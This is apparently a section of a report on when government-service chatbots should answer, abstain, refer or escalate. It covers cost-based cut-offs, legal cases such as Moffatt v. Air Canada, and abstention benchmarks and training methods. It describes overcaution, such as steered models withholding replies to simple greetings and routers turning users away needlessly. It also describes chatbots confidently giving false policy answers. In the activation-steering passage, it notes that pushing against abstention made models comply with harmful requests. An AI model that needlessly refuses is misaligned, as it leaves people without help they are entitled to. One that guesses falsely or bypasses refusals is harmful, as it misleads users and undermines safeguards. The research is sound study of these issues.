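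Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be. The evidence does not show that the employee mentioned the rule on late claims. A caller who already believes the chatbot has little reason to ask about that rule, so helpline staff can easily miss the chatbot's mistake.

The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it carries little weight as precedent. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by the lawyer Barry Sookman, calls the decision an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with automated tools that followed a fixed program.

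The case also shows why an operator's legal bill is a poor estimate of W. If only one misled customer in 50 goes to a tribunal, and each successful claim costs the airline 812 dollars, the airline pays about 16 dollars per wrong answer, while each misled customer loses about 651 dollars. With an escalation cost of 10 dollars and h at 0.04, the cut-off is 0.34 based on the airline's costs and 0.94 based on the customers' losses. A public service should use the second figure, since it exists to serve the people who would bear the loss.

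### What later cases and rules add

The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) explains that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because none of the pages they cited connected the publishers to scams. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the results. Techdirt adds that, according to the Pew Research Center, Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears.

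Google said it would appeal, so the ruling may not last. The case still suggests that W should include harm to anyone an answer describes, because the false answers were about the publishers, who had not asked the questions.

Neither case involved a public body, and people who rely on official guidance may have less legal protection than Moffatt had. The political damage can still be serious. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, report that a New York City official cited the Air Canada case as the kind of incident a government service could not accept. The city's MyCity chatbot nevertheless contradicted city policy on basic topics and could have led users to break the law. The city responded by adding a disclaimer and describing the launch as a test period. A disclaimer does little to reduce W if users keep acting on the answers.

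A recent Australian rule makes people who use AI responsible for checking its output. *Fair Work Commission AI disclosure rules now in force for employers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that since 20 October 2026, anyone using generative AI in a Fair Work Commission case has had to disclose it and have a person verify every fact. This may catch some errors before they do harm. It probably also makes the consequences worse when an error gets through, because someone who files a chatbot's invented rule without checking it has now broken the Commission's rules too.

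### Different cut-offs for different topics

One cut-off for a whole service would be too strict for some questions and too lax for others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out Chow's framework with a rejection cost that can vary with the question, so the cut-off can vary too. This table keeps the earlier figures for advisers and users (E = £5, h = 0.04, R = £2 and u = 0.15) and changes only W, again with invented values.

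| Question | W | Cost of escalating | Cost of referring | If the system does not answer | Answer only above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for registering a company | £10 | £5.40 | £3.50 | Refer | 0.65 |
| Minimum wage for a payroll | £100 | £9 | £17 | Escalate | 0.91 |
| Deadline for fixing a ballot signature | £1,000 | £45 | £152 | Escalate | 0.955 |

The software then has to identify the topic, and it can get that wrong too. When a question could belong to two topics, using the higher value of W is safer.

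If the system rarely reaches the cut-off on a topic, the builder can stop using the model to write answers on that topic. Stanley and Lettie suggest matching certain high-stakes questions to replies that people have approved in advance, and leaving the rest to the model. This would work well for questions about a ballot deadline, because the same few sentences apply to every voter in the state, although someone has to update them when the law changes.

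### A separate cost for misdescribed authority

Presenting a forecast as official guidance can do harm even when the figure is right. The decision rule so far only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so it needs a separate penalty, M, for this error.

Suppose the system has a figure with a 0.95 chance of being right, from a passage with a 0.80 chance of being official guidance. W is £100 and M is £50. If the two costs simply add up, presenting the figure as a rule costs

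0.05 × £100 + 0.20 × £50 = £15

Passing the question to a person costs £9, less than answering would, so the system should not present the figure as a rule. A builder who counted only W would have put the cost of answering at £5 and let the system answer.

The system can also report the figure and name its issuer without calling it a rule. That avoids M, but the user has to do some checking, which might cost £3. The total is £8, slightly less than escalating, so the attributed answer is the best choice here. A system that used a single cut-off on the combined probability, about 0.76, would send the question to staff instead.

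M should depend on how the fault would affect the user. It would be small for describing an accepted recommendation as a decision, and much larger for presenting the £13.18 estimate as the new rate.

### Badly calibrated confidence

The cut-off works only if the scores are well calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that any constant bias in the scores raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the scores are 0.10 too high, a cut-off of 0.91 lets through answers with only a 0.81 chance of being right. Those answers cost £19 each on average, whereas escalating the question costs £9.

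An average over all topics can hide large errors in a system's estimate of its own accuracy. In one set of tests, GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80 per cent, close to its actual 78 per cent, but it was 38 percentage points too low on loan applications and 27 points too high on toxic comments. A service with errors like these would pass many easy questions to its staff on one topic and give bad answers on another. The builder therefore needs marked results for each topic.

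Those results will be incomplete if staff see only the questions that the system escalates, because nobody will mark the answers it gives by itself. Suppose the answers at one confidence level are right 80 per cent of the time. There is about a one-in-three chance that the first five that staff review are all correct. The system might then estimate that such answers are always right, stop escalating them, and never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

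Saketos and colleagues get round this by estimating accuracy as the lowest figure that is still statistically plausible given the reviews so far. But this estimate rises slowly. By their formula, a service planning for 50,000 questions would need 140 correct reviews in a row before the estimate passed 0.91. A simpler remedy is to have staff check a random sample of the answers the system gives, which would work with an ordinary average.

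### Overloaded staff

The rule also assumes that E stays the same however many questions are waiting, but each escalation delays the ones behind it. Saketos and colleagues add a penalty for this delay to E, so the cut-off falls as the queue grows. They tested this by simulating expert review of mathematics and medical exam questions. Ignoring the queue did no harm when the experts finished each question before the next one arrived, but it raised the overall penalty once they fell behind.

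Suppose staff finish a question every two minutes and each minute of waiting costs a user 10p. With 20 questions already in the queue, the next user waits about 42 minutes, at a cost of £4.20. That raises E from £5 to £9.20, and the cut-off for the wage question drops from 0.91 to about 0.87. With 100 in the queue it would drop to about 0.71. (This counts only the new user's own wait, so the full cost is higher.)

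Answering less reliably on the busiest days is an uncomfortable policy for a public service. Those days often follow a Budget or a change in the rules, when the confidence scores are also least trustworthy. Once about 40 questions are waiting, referring the employer becomes a better option than escalating, so the cut-off never falls below 0.83. The ballot question should still go to a person at that point, because a voter's mistake would do so much more harm. Staff time then goes to the questions with the highest stakes, as long as urgent ones can jump the queue.

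### Whether harm can have a price

Many people will object, with good reason, that nobody can honestly put a price on a lost vote or a missed benefit. Money is a poor measure of losing a vote, and £100 means much more to someone on benefits than to a large employer. The rule also adds everyone's costs together, so small savings for many people can justify a serious loss to one person who never agreed to the exchange.

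The reply is that any fixed cut-off implies a price, whether or not anyone has written one down. Rearranging the rule gives

W = E / (1 − cut-off − h)

With E at £5 and h at 0.04, a service that sets its cut-off at 0.90 because it is a round number is assuming that a wrong answer costs about £83. A cut-off of 0.95 implies a cost of £500. Answering whenever the system is more likely right than wrong, a cut-off of 0.50, implies about £11. Few managers would defend £11 as the cost of a wrong answer about voting, but some might well approve the cut-off that implies it.

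If the model decides when to escalate, whoever picks the model is also choosing, probably without knowing it, how heavily to weigh an error against an escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked each whether to act on it or escalate. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. For GPT-5-mini it was 53 per cent, which implies that an error counts as only about twice as bad as an escalation. For GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company, it was 91 per cent, which implies about 11 times as bad. For two other models the estimate was above 100 per cent, which no finite ratio can explain.

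The reply shows that a price is unavoidable, but not that any particular price is fair. When the cut-off is high, the implied price also changes sharply with small changes in how often advisers are wrong. If they are wrong 3 per cent of the time instead of 4, a cut-off of 0.95 implies £250 instead of £500. It may be easier to ask officials and user groups what error rate they would accept, such as how many wrong ballot deadlines in every 1,000 answers, and to publish the limit they choose along with the price it implies.

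## Getting the model to hold back

A cut-off does nothing until some part of the system enforces it. Without that enforcement, language models seldom decline to answer. The assistants in the EBU's news test refused 0.5 per cent of questions, and the rate for questions about government services is about as low.

### Abstention on GOV.UK questions

The ODI's benchmark of GOV.UK questions is the published test closest to the work of a public service. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built it from 2,781 of the site's pages, as they describe in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote several questions and answers from each page for invented users of different ages, incomes and regions, imitating the style of posts on public forums. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on 16 subjects, including benefits and childcare. Three people checked a sample of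 100 pairs twice.

The researchers tested 11 models, which had to answer from memory because the test did not include search. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. A smaller model split every answer into separate claims and checked each one against the expected answer. The score combines two numbers:

- precision, the share of the answer's claims that the expected answer supports
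- recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1

The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the expected answer has 10 facts and a model makes 16 claims, 12 of them supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and the score is 0.86.

Without examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The medians were all higher, because most answers were good and a minority were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2, for instance, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81.

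The models abstained on between 0 and 1.4 per cent of questions. Adding three sample questions with answers to the prompt made little difference, with the highest rate rising to 1.6 per cent. These figures may be too high, because the software that counted abstentions wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150. Without the examples, only Kimi K2's rate was clearly above that level of error.

The benchmark does not test whether those abstentions were warranted. Every question came from a page that answers it, so a model that had memorised GOV.UK perfectly would never need to abstain. The researchers also removed abstentions before scoring, so the scores do not show whether the withheld answers would have been worse than the rest. But ChatGPT 5.2 abstained on only one of its 500 questions, and many of its answers scored badly, so abstaining prevented at most one bad answer.

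The scores may be too high. Claude's answers averaged about 17 more claims than the expected answers, yet an average score of 0.87 is possible only if the judge found, on average, at least 77 per cent of an answer's claims in the expected answer. Repetition could explain some of that, but the judge was a small model and probably lenient too. I trust the scores more for comparing models than as error rates.

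### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. The first errors come from initial training on large amounts of text, when the model cannot tell some true statements from false ones. For example, no pattern in language reveals a stranger's birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that when staff asked a chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates.

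Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting that it doesn't know.

Suppose a model is sure to get 70 questions out of 100 right and has a 30 per cent chance on each of the others. If it guesses on those, it will get about 79 right in total. If it leaves them unanswered, it will score 70 and look like the weaker model.

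The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If t is the confidence the tester wants, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* quotes a proposed instruction that informs the model of this penalty before it answers. For t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The guessing model above would then score 79 − (21 × 9) = −110, while the cautious one would still score 70.

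A builder can't change the public leaderboards, but can use this scoring to choose between models. The cut-off that the cost rule gave for each topic sets the penalty. The cut-off of 0.91 for the minimum wage question gives a penalty of about 10 points, and the cut-off of 0.955 for the ballot deadline gives about 21.

Wider use faces obstacles. heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* points out that companies also use benchmarks to advertise their models, so new scoring would reorder the rankings and threaten some companies' business. The instruction also depends on the model being able to estimate its own confidence reasonably well. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence will keep answering and losing points, at least until somebody trains it under the new scoring.

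### Questions with no good answer

A low abstention rate is easier to interpret on questions that a model should not answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets and sorts them into six types. The examples here are invented to suit a public service.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What will the minimum wage be in 2035? |
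| The question assumes something false | How do I put £13.44, the new minimum wage, into payroll? |
| The model's knowledge may be out of date | What does it cost to register a company now? |
| The answer depends on a point of view | Is the minimum wage high enough? |
| A fact about the situation is missing | I turned 21 during this pay period. How much am I owed? |
| The user's meaning is unclear | What is the living wage? |

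The 20 models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Another model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. Results varied between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost no abstentions on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

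Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. Letting models reason for longer generally raised accuracy further without improving abstention, although results for o1 were mixed. The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

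Results for slightly newer models are similar. Without search, o4-mini, Kimi K2 and two versions of Qwen3-235B each abstained on 50 to 53 per cent of a related set of unanswerable questions. These models are also well behind the best of late 2026, so a builder should run a test like this on the model the service will use.

Models often identify what is wrong with a question but may still answer it. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, checked the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 404 questions with no valid answer. In nearly four cases out of five, the reasoning identified what was wrong with the question. But in 43 per cent of those cases, the model then invented an assumption and answered anyway. Li and Gu illustrate this with a separate problem, which asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. A fix for such cases has to change what the model does after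 it has found the problem.

### What search changes

Retrieving documents can make a model more likely to answer questions it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a search tool. With search, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent.

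One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall. With search, its abstention rate dropped from 61 to 28 per cent. For most of the models, search did far more good than harm. The other eight went from about 53 to 50 per cent on average, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by nearly 13 percentage points. Kimi K2 didn't get worse at abstaining.

Whether a model abstains depends more on what the search returns than on whether it searches at all. Xie and colleagues sorted the unanswerable questions by the documents that came back. The six models in this comparison abstained 16 to 20 per cent of the time when every document seemed to support an answer, and 89 to 99 per cent of the time when every document indicated that there was no answer. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13 to 22 per cent of the results, because people mostly write down what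 they know.

Official guidance has the same bias. In May 2026, GOV.UK had a page estimating the April 2027 wage, but a search for that wage could easily miss any statement that it was still undecided. A developer who knows of such a gap can add a short note to the index: "The government has not yet announced the rates for April 2027." Xie and colleagues tried something similar by adding ten artificial documents for each question, but abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points. They suspect that the documents ranked too low in the search results. A service that controls its own search can put the note first, but somebody has to delete it on Budget day.

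Earlier turns of a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question just after a run of answerable ones. A test that asks every question in a fresh conversation would miss this effect.

### Training a model to abstain

If models guess because training rewards it, changing the rewards should teach them to stop. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tried this in *Abstain-R1* with Qwen2.5 3B, which is small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. They first trained it on 4,600 worked examples, some of which ended in an abstention and an explanation of what was missing. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. About 30 per cent of the questions at this stage had no answer.

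| Reply | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

The explanation earns most of the reward on the unanswerable questions, so the model can't get full reward by just saying "I don't know". After training, the model abstained on 68 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from 9 per cent, and gave the right explanation on 55 per cent, up from almost none. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 49 to 57 per cent, but it still abstained on a fifth of them. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, abstained on only 52 per cent of the unanswerable questions but got 79 per cent of the answerable ones right.

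Two variations show how closely the behaviour follows the reward. When Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of training, accuracy on the answerable ones reached 67.5 per cent, but abstention on unanswerable questions fell to 4 per cent, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. When they kept those questions but removed the penalty for needless abstention, the model abstained on 82 per cent of the unanswerable questions and 36 per cent of the answerable ones.

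The scheme does not teach a model to respect a confidence cut-off, however. On a question that has an answer, a wrong guess scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so guessing is better even when the model has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Let q be the probability that the question has no answer, and p the probability of answering correctly if it has one. Abstaining with the right explanation pays only when

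q − (1 − q) > (1 − q)p

For p = 0.5, q must be above 0.6. The model therefore learns to spot defective questions but not to hold back when a sound question is too hard for it, and a public service needs it to do both.

AbstentionOPSD requires much less training. Li and Gu gave one copy of a model a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information was sufficient and abstain otherwise. They trained a second copy, without the instruction, to match the first copy's probabilities for each next token. The training used only ten updates and a single problem, about a payphone call with the rate missing. When the researchers restored the rate, training no longer increased abstention, so the effect depended on the missing information.

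The table below compares the results of both methods with those of prompting alone. The two models were evaluated on different tests, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

| Model | Change | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 9.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% |
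| Qwen3-4B | None | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Two-sentence instruction | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | AbstentionOPSD | 86.1% | 3.2% |

Training beats prompting on the unanswerable questions in both cases, but more than half of the questions in Li and Gu's test were unanswerable. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 questions to a public service are unanswerable. At the rates Li and Gu measured, the prompted and the trained Qwen3-4B would each give about 99 wrong or unfinished replies. The trained model would do better on the 50 but slightly worse on the other 950, and it would abstain needlessly about 30 times, compared with 6 for the prompted model. Prompting alone looks like the better choice for that service.

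Li and Gu also acknowledge that their method can't help with factual errors that even the prompted copy doesn't detect. Mistaking a forecast for a rule could easily be one of these errors, because nothing in the question appears to be missing.

### Abstention and refusal inside the model

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that declining harmful requests and being cautious about evidence are distinct but connected behaviours. Companies already train their models to decline harmful requests, but more of this training may not make the models more cautious about evidence. Lim, Kim and colleagues looked for both behaviours in the activations (the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text) of three open models.

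They took the difference between the average activations for answerable and unanswerable questions, which gives a direction in the space of possible activations. They did this for missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises, then extracted the component the three directions shared. They also derived a refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The similarity between the abstention and refusal directions ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

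The researchers then added each direction to the activations while the models were answering. They asked Llama who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but when they pushed Llama towards abstention, it replied that there was no record of any such person. When they pushed it towards refusal, it replied that it could not provide information on that. The push towards abstention made the models hold back on about 90 per cent of the trivia questions they had previously answered.

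The reply about Cleopatra is an abstention by the study's definition, but it is also false. A benefits service would make the same mistake if it told someone that no such benefit exists. A builder who measures only how often a model holds back would count such a reply as a success.

The push also made models hold back when there was nothing to be cautious about. On 50 conversational openers, the share of replies that held back rose from 8–14 per cent to 64–90 per cent, depending on the model. When asked "Hey man, what's up?", Llama replied that there was no prior conversation or context. Lim and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent a general tendency to withhold a response. Pushing the other way made models comply with harmful requests they would normally decline, so anyone who alters abstention inside a model also has to retest its safety.

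### Prompts, training and outside checks

Prompting is the easiest change to make, and it helps. Xie and colleagues tested three prompting methods on six models with search. An instruction that allowed abstention raised the average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50 to 60 per cent. Examples of good abstentions raised it to 63 per cent, and a separate step in which the model first judged whether the question was answerable raised it to 61.5 per cent. Each method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two percentage points.

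The results behind these averages differ widely between models. The plain instruction raised abstention by 16 points in Qwen3-235B without lowering accuracy, but by only 3 points in o4-mini. In Llama 3.3 70B, it raised abstention by 17 points and lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. When builders switch models, they therefore need to retest even a prompt that worked well.

A prompt also can't reliably enforce a confidence threshold. An instruction to answer only above 91 per cent confidence relies on the model's own estimates, which can be far too high. If the prompt sets no threshold, the model applies its own. In tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini's was about 53 per cent.

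Training can change the behaviour more deeply, but builders need a model whose weights they can modify, and they have to repeat the work whenever a better model comes out. Training also sets one level of caution for every topic, unless it teaches the model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt.

An outside check is ordinary software that compares the estimated probability with the cut-off and blocks the answer if the probability is lower. The cut-off can be 0.65 for a question about a company fee and 0.955 for one about a ballot deadline, and staff can change either number in a minute. The check works with any model, and nothing a user types can override it. For these reasons, it is the right place to enforce the cut-off.

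An outside check is only as good as its scores. In the invented results used earlier to choose a cut-off, a check at 0.90 blocks 300 of 1,000 answers, of which 81 are wrong and 219 are right. Better scores would block fewer right answers, and the model's activations may provide such scores for some questions. Li and Gu trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen3-4B that separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.957. But many of their unanswerable questions were exam or mathematics problems with a fact removed, and a missing fact is probably easier to detect than an outdated rule. The similar classifier in the test on retrieved passages reached only 0.70 to 0.78.

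A sensible design uses a prompt and an outside check together:

1. The prompt allows the model to abstain on all or part of a question, and includes an example of a good answer and a good abstention.
2. The model records in a separate field whether it has answered and what information is missing. Software can read this field directly, without another model having to guess whether a paragraph counts as an abstention.
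3. The outside check examines every answer the model does give, using the labels, the support for each claim and the cut-off for the topic.
4. The system holds back if either the model or the check calls for it. The model cannot overrule the check.

The two parts catch different problems. If someone asks how much they are owed but leaves out their age, the passages may be good guidance, and the model is better placed to notice the missing fact. If someone asks in May 2026 about the April 2027 minimum wage, the check is better placed to catch the problem. A passage that gives £13.18 without its warning looks like a complete answer, and Xie and colleagues found that models rarely abstain in that situation. The check can still block the sentence "The minimum wage will be £13.18", because the passage's label marks it as official analysis and lists no dates in force.

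## Choosing what to say instead of a full answer

After the outside check blocks "The minimum wage will be £13.18", the system still has to send the user something. Sometimes the sentence only needs rewording to show whose figure it is. At other times the system has nothing reliable to offer and should pass the question to a person. The options below are ordered roughly from least to most extra work for users and staff.

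### Answering with attribution

A system should attribute a claim when a passage clearly supports it but is not official guidance. It should give the user the claim and name the source, using a verb that matches what the source did. For example, the Low Pay Commission estimates or recommends, a minister announces, and a newspaper reports.

A sentence with the right verb can still mislead. "The Commission projects a minimum wage of £13.18 for April 2027" names the right body and presents the figure as a projection, but it wrongly suggests that the Commission was predicting the government's decision. A safer version is "The Low Pay Commission estimates that the adult rate would have to be about £13.18 to stay at two-thirds of median earnings. The government will decide the actual rate." The second sentence is worth including because someone filling in a payroll form may copy the number and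 skip the words before it.

### Answering part of the question

If the sources support only some of the claims in an answer, the system can give those claims and state what is missing. GOV.UK Chat does this when it can't find a complete answer on GOV.UK, and guides the user to the most relevant pages. Where guidance is limited, GDS prefers a partial answer that acknowledges the gap, or no answer, to a misleading one.

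A partial answer is misleading when the missing part changes the meaning of the rest. Public Sector Network describes answers that state a general rule correctly but omit an exception or a threshold. It also reports that the Chat answers GDS did not count as accurate were often partly correct. Suppose a chatbot tells an employer that the apprentice rate from April 2027 is £8.31, but leaves out that this covers only apprentices who are under 19 or in their first year. The employer could then underpay a 22-year-old in the second year of training by £4.90 an hour.

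Checking claims one at a time can separate a rule from its exception. If the general rule scores 0.96 and the exception scores 0.85, a filter with a cut-off of 0.91 keeps the rule and deletes the exception. The software should therefore treat a rule and its conditions as one claim, and keep or drop them together.

### Asking a question back

Sometimes the missing fact is about the user. According to daily.dev, GOV.UK Chat can now ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. The user gets a short question, preferably with a reason, such as "How old are you? The minimum wage depends on your age."

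Each question adds a step, and some users will leave. If a tenth of them give up at every question, about 27 per cent will have left after three. *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* comes from a GOV.UK team that is working on how to personalise answers without adding steps. For the minimum wage, the system can often skip the question and list every rate, because there are only a few. It needs to ask when no short list would cover the possibilities, such as when someone who turned 21 during a pay period wants to know how much they are owed.

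Asking the user for more information is useless if the evidence does not contain the answer. In May 2026, a chatbot could not have worked out the wage for April 2027 from any fact about the user, so asking for the user's age would only have caused a delay before it abstained.

### Referring, abstaining and escalating

Referral is suitable when the system can't answer a question reliably but can locate the answer, or when the user has to do a task in person. The system gives the user a specific page or helpline and, ideally, a few words about what to look for there. A link to a home page barely counts as a referral, and a link to the page that the system has just found unclear may leave the user with the same problem.

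Abstention is for claims that no passage supports well enough. It goes wrong when the reply denies the claim instead of saying that evidence is lacking, as Llama's reply about Cleopatra did. "I could not find a benefit for this" is safer than "There is no benefit for this".

Escalation makes sense when a mistake would do enough harm to justify the staff time and a person could plausibly find the answer. The user should know who will reply and when. Escalation fails if nobody replies in time or if staff know no more than the system does. For example, an adviser in May 2026 could not have given the April 2027 rate either.

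GOV.UK Chat's official record describes no escalation. Under "Human review", DSIT describes users checking the linked pages, so the human reviewer is the person who asked the question. Chat also rejects any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number, and tells the user so. That protects privacy, but in a service with escalation the same filter would reject a message from someone who typed a phone number to request a call, so such a service needs a separate form for contact details.

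### A decision table

The system can make most of these choices using the two probabilities it stores, one for support and one for the authority label. Support is high if its probability meets the cut-off for the topic. The label counts as guidance if the probability that the passage is official guidance (or law) meets the same cut-off, as other if the probability that it is something else does, and as unknown otherwise. To state a claim as a rule, the system also needs the probability that the passage both supports the claim and is official guidance (or law) to meet the cut-off. If it doesn't, the system treats the label as unknown.

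| Support for the claim | Authority label | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| High | Guidance | The claim, stated as a rule, with a link |
| High | Other | The claim, attributed to the body or person who made it, with a note of who decides |
| High | Unknown | The claim, attributed, with a warning that its standing is unclear; escalation if the user has to act on it |
| Low | Guidance | The parts that the guidance does support, a statement of what is missing and a link; escalation if a mistake would be serious |
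| Low | Other | No claim; a referral to the body that makes the rule |
| Low | Unknown | An abstention; escalation if a mistake would be serious and a person could find out |

For the minimum wage, the cut-off for labelling a passage as guidance was 0.91. A passage with a 0.95 chance of supporting the claim and a 0.80 chance of being guidance has high support but an unknown label, because 0.80 is below the cut-off. The user gets an attributed answer, which also had the lowest loss in the earlier example.

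Before using the table, the system should search again if support is low, because a better passage may exist. It should also ask the user for more information or list the alternatives if the answer depends on a fact about them, such as their age or where they live. A rule without dates showing when it is in force belongs in the unknown rows, even if its source is official.

The table applies to each claim separately, so one reply can combine several rows. In a May 2026 reply, the system could state the £12.71 rate as a rule, attribute the £13.18 estimate to its source and abstain on the rate for April 2027.

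### How GOV.UK Chat chooses

GOV.UK Chat first uses a question router, in which a language model picks a response strategy from a fixed set instead of following a decision tree. For example, GDS says the router distinguishes between greetings, requests for advice and questions for GOV.UK content.

Chat does not fulfil requests for advice but is meant to offer the user a constructive next step, which this report calls a policy refusal with a referral. If an employer asks "Should I hire an apprentice or a trained worker?", a reasonable reply would explain that Chat can't advise on the choice and link to the rules on employing each. "Can I pay my apprentice £8.31?" is harder to classify, because it asks for a decision about one person's pay but published guidance may answer it completely. A router that too readily classifies questions as requests for advice would turn that employer away unnecessarily.

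The builder has to apply the decision table after the search, because support and labels depend on the passages found. A router that classifies only the question can't apply the table. For example, a question about next year's minimum wage looks just as routine in May, when nobody has set the rate, as it does in December.

In Chat, a language model also checks each finished reply for advice, language, tone and quality, and the user sees the reply only if it passes, according to DSIT. The record dates from a 2025 test with up to 2,000 users, and the only text-writing model it names is Claude Sonnet 4, so the checker may have been the same model as the writer and prone to the same errors. The published list of checks also doesn't mention the standing of a source. A checker using that list could let through "The minimum wage will be £13.18", because the sentence contains no advice and its tone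 is acceptable.

The need for fast answers makes it harder to check them before release. daily.dev reports that Chat's accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent over two public pilots, but newer models increased the average wait to 10.7 seconds, which users found too slow. GDS is considering showing each answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Users could then read a rule before the checker had confirmed that the model included the exception. A compromise would be to show a rule only after the model has written its conditions and the checker has approved the whole passage.

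### What a good abstention contains

A good abstention includes what is known, whose statement it is, what the system could not establish, where to look and how to reach a person. For someone who asked in May 2026 about the minimum wage in April 2027, a poor one would be:

> I'm sorry, but I can't provide information about future wage rates. Please consult official sources.

The first sentence sounds like a policy refusal, so the user can't tell whether the rate doesn't exist yet or the chatbot isn't allowed to discuss it. The second could lead the user straight to the Low Pay Commission's £13.18, with no warning about what the figure is. A better reply would be:

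> I couldn't find an announced minimum wage for April 2027. The rate for people aged 21 and over is now £12.71 an hour. In April, the Low Pay Commission, which advises the government, estimated that the rate would need to be about £13.18 to stay at two-thirds of median earnings. That estimate is not the new rate and shouldn't be used for payroll. The new rates should appear in the autumn on GOV.UK's page "National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage rates". You can phone Acas with questions about what you should be paid now.

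The reply starts with what the system couldn't find because that is what the user asked about. "I couldn't find" is safer than "the government has not decided" because a failed search doesn't prove that no announcement exists. The system can use the firmer wording if staff have added a dated note to the index confirming that the government has not announced the rates.

The reply includes the £13.18 estimate because anyone who searches for the 2027 wage will probably find it anyway, and here it at least comes with an explanation. There is still a case for leaving it out, since it makes the reply longer and a hurried reader could misuse it. The last sentence of the reply suggests Acas only for questions about current pay, because its advisers could not have known the future rate.

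### What AI developers' own rules require

Companies that build language models publish rules for how the models should behave, and these rules address some of the same questions. The current version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, was published on 29 October 2026 and has honesty and transparency among its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises.

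The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. It also tells a model that can't carry out an instruction to say so explicitly and then attempt the rest, which comes close to a rule for partial answers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The new text tells the model to ask for clarification when it needs to and, if it can, to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so teach the model little about difficult cases. Deciding whether to mention an official body's estimate of a rate that nobody has set is one such difficult case.

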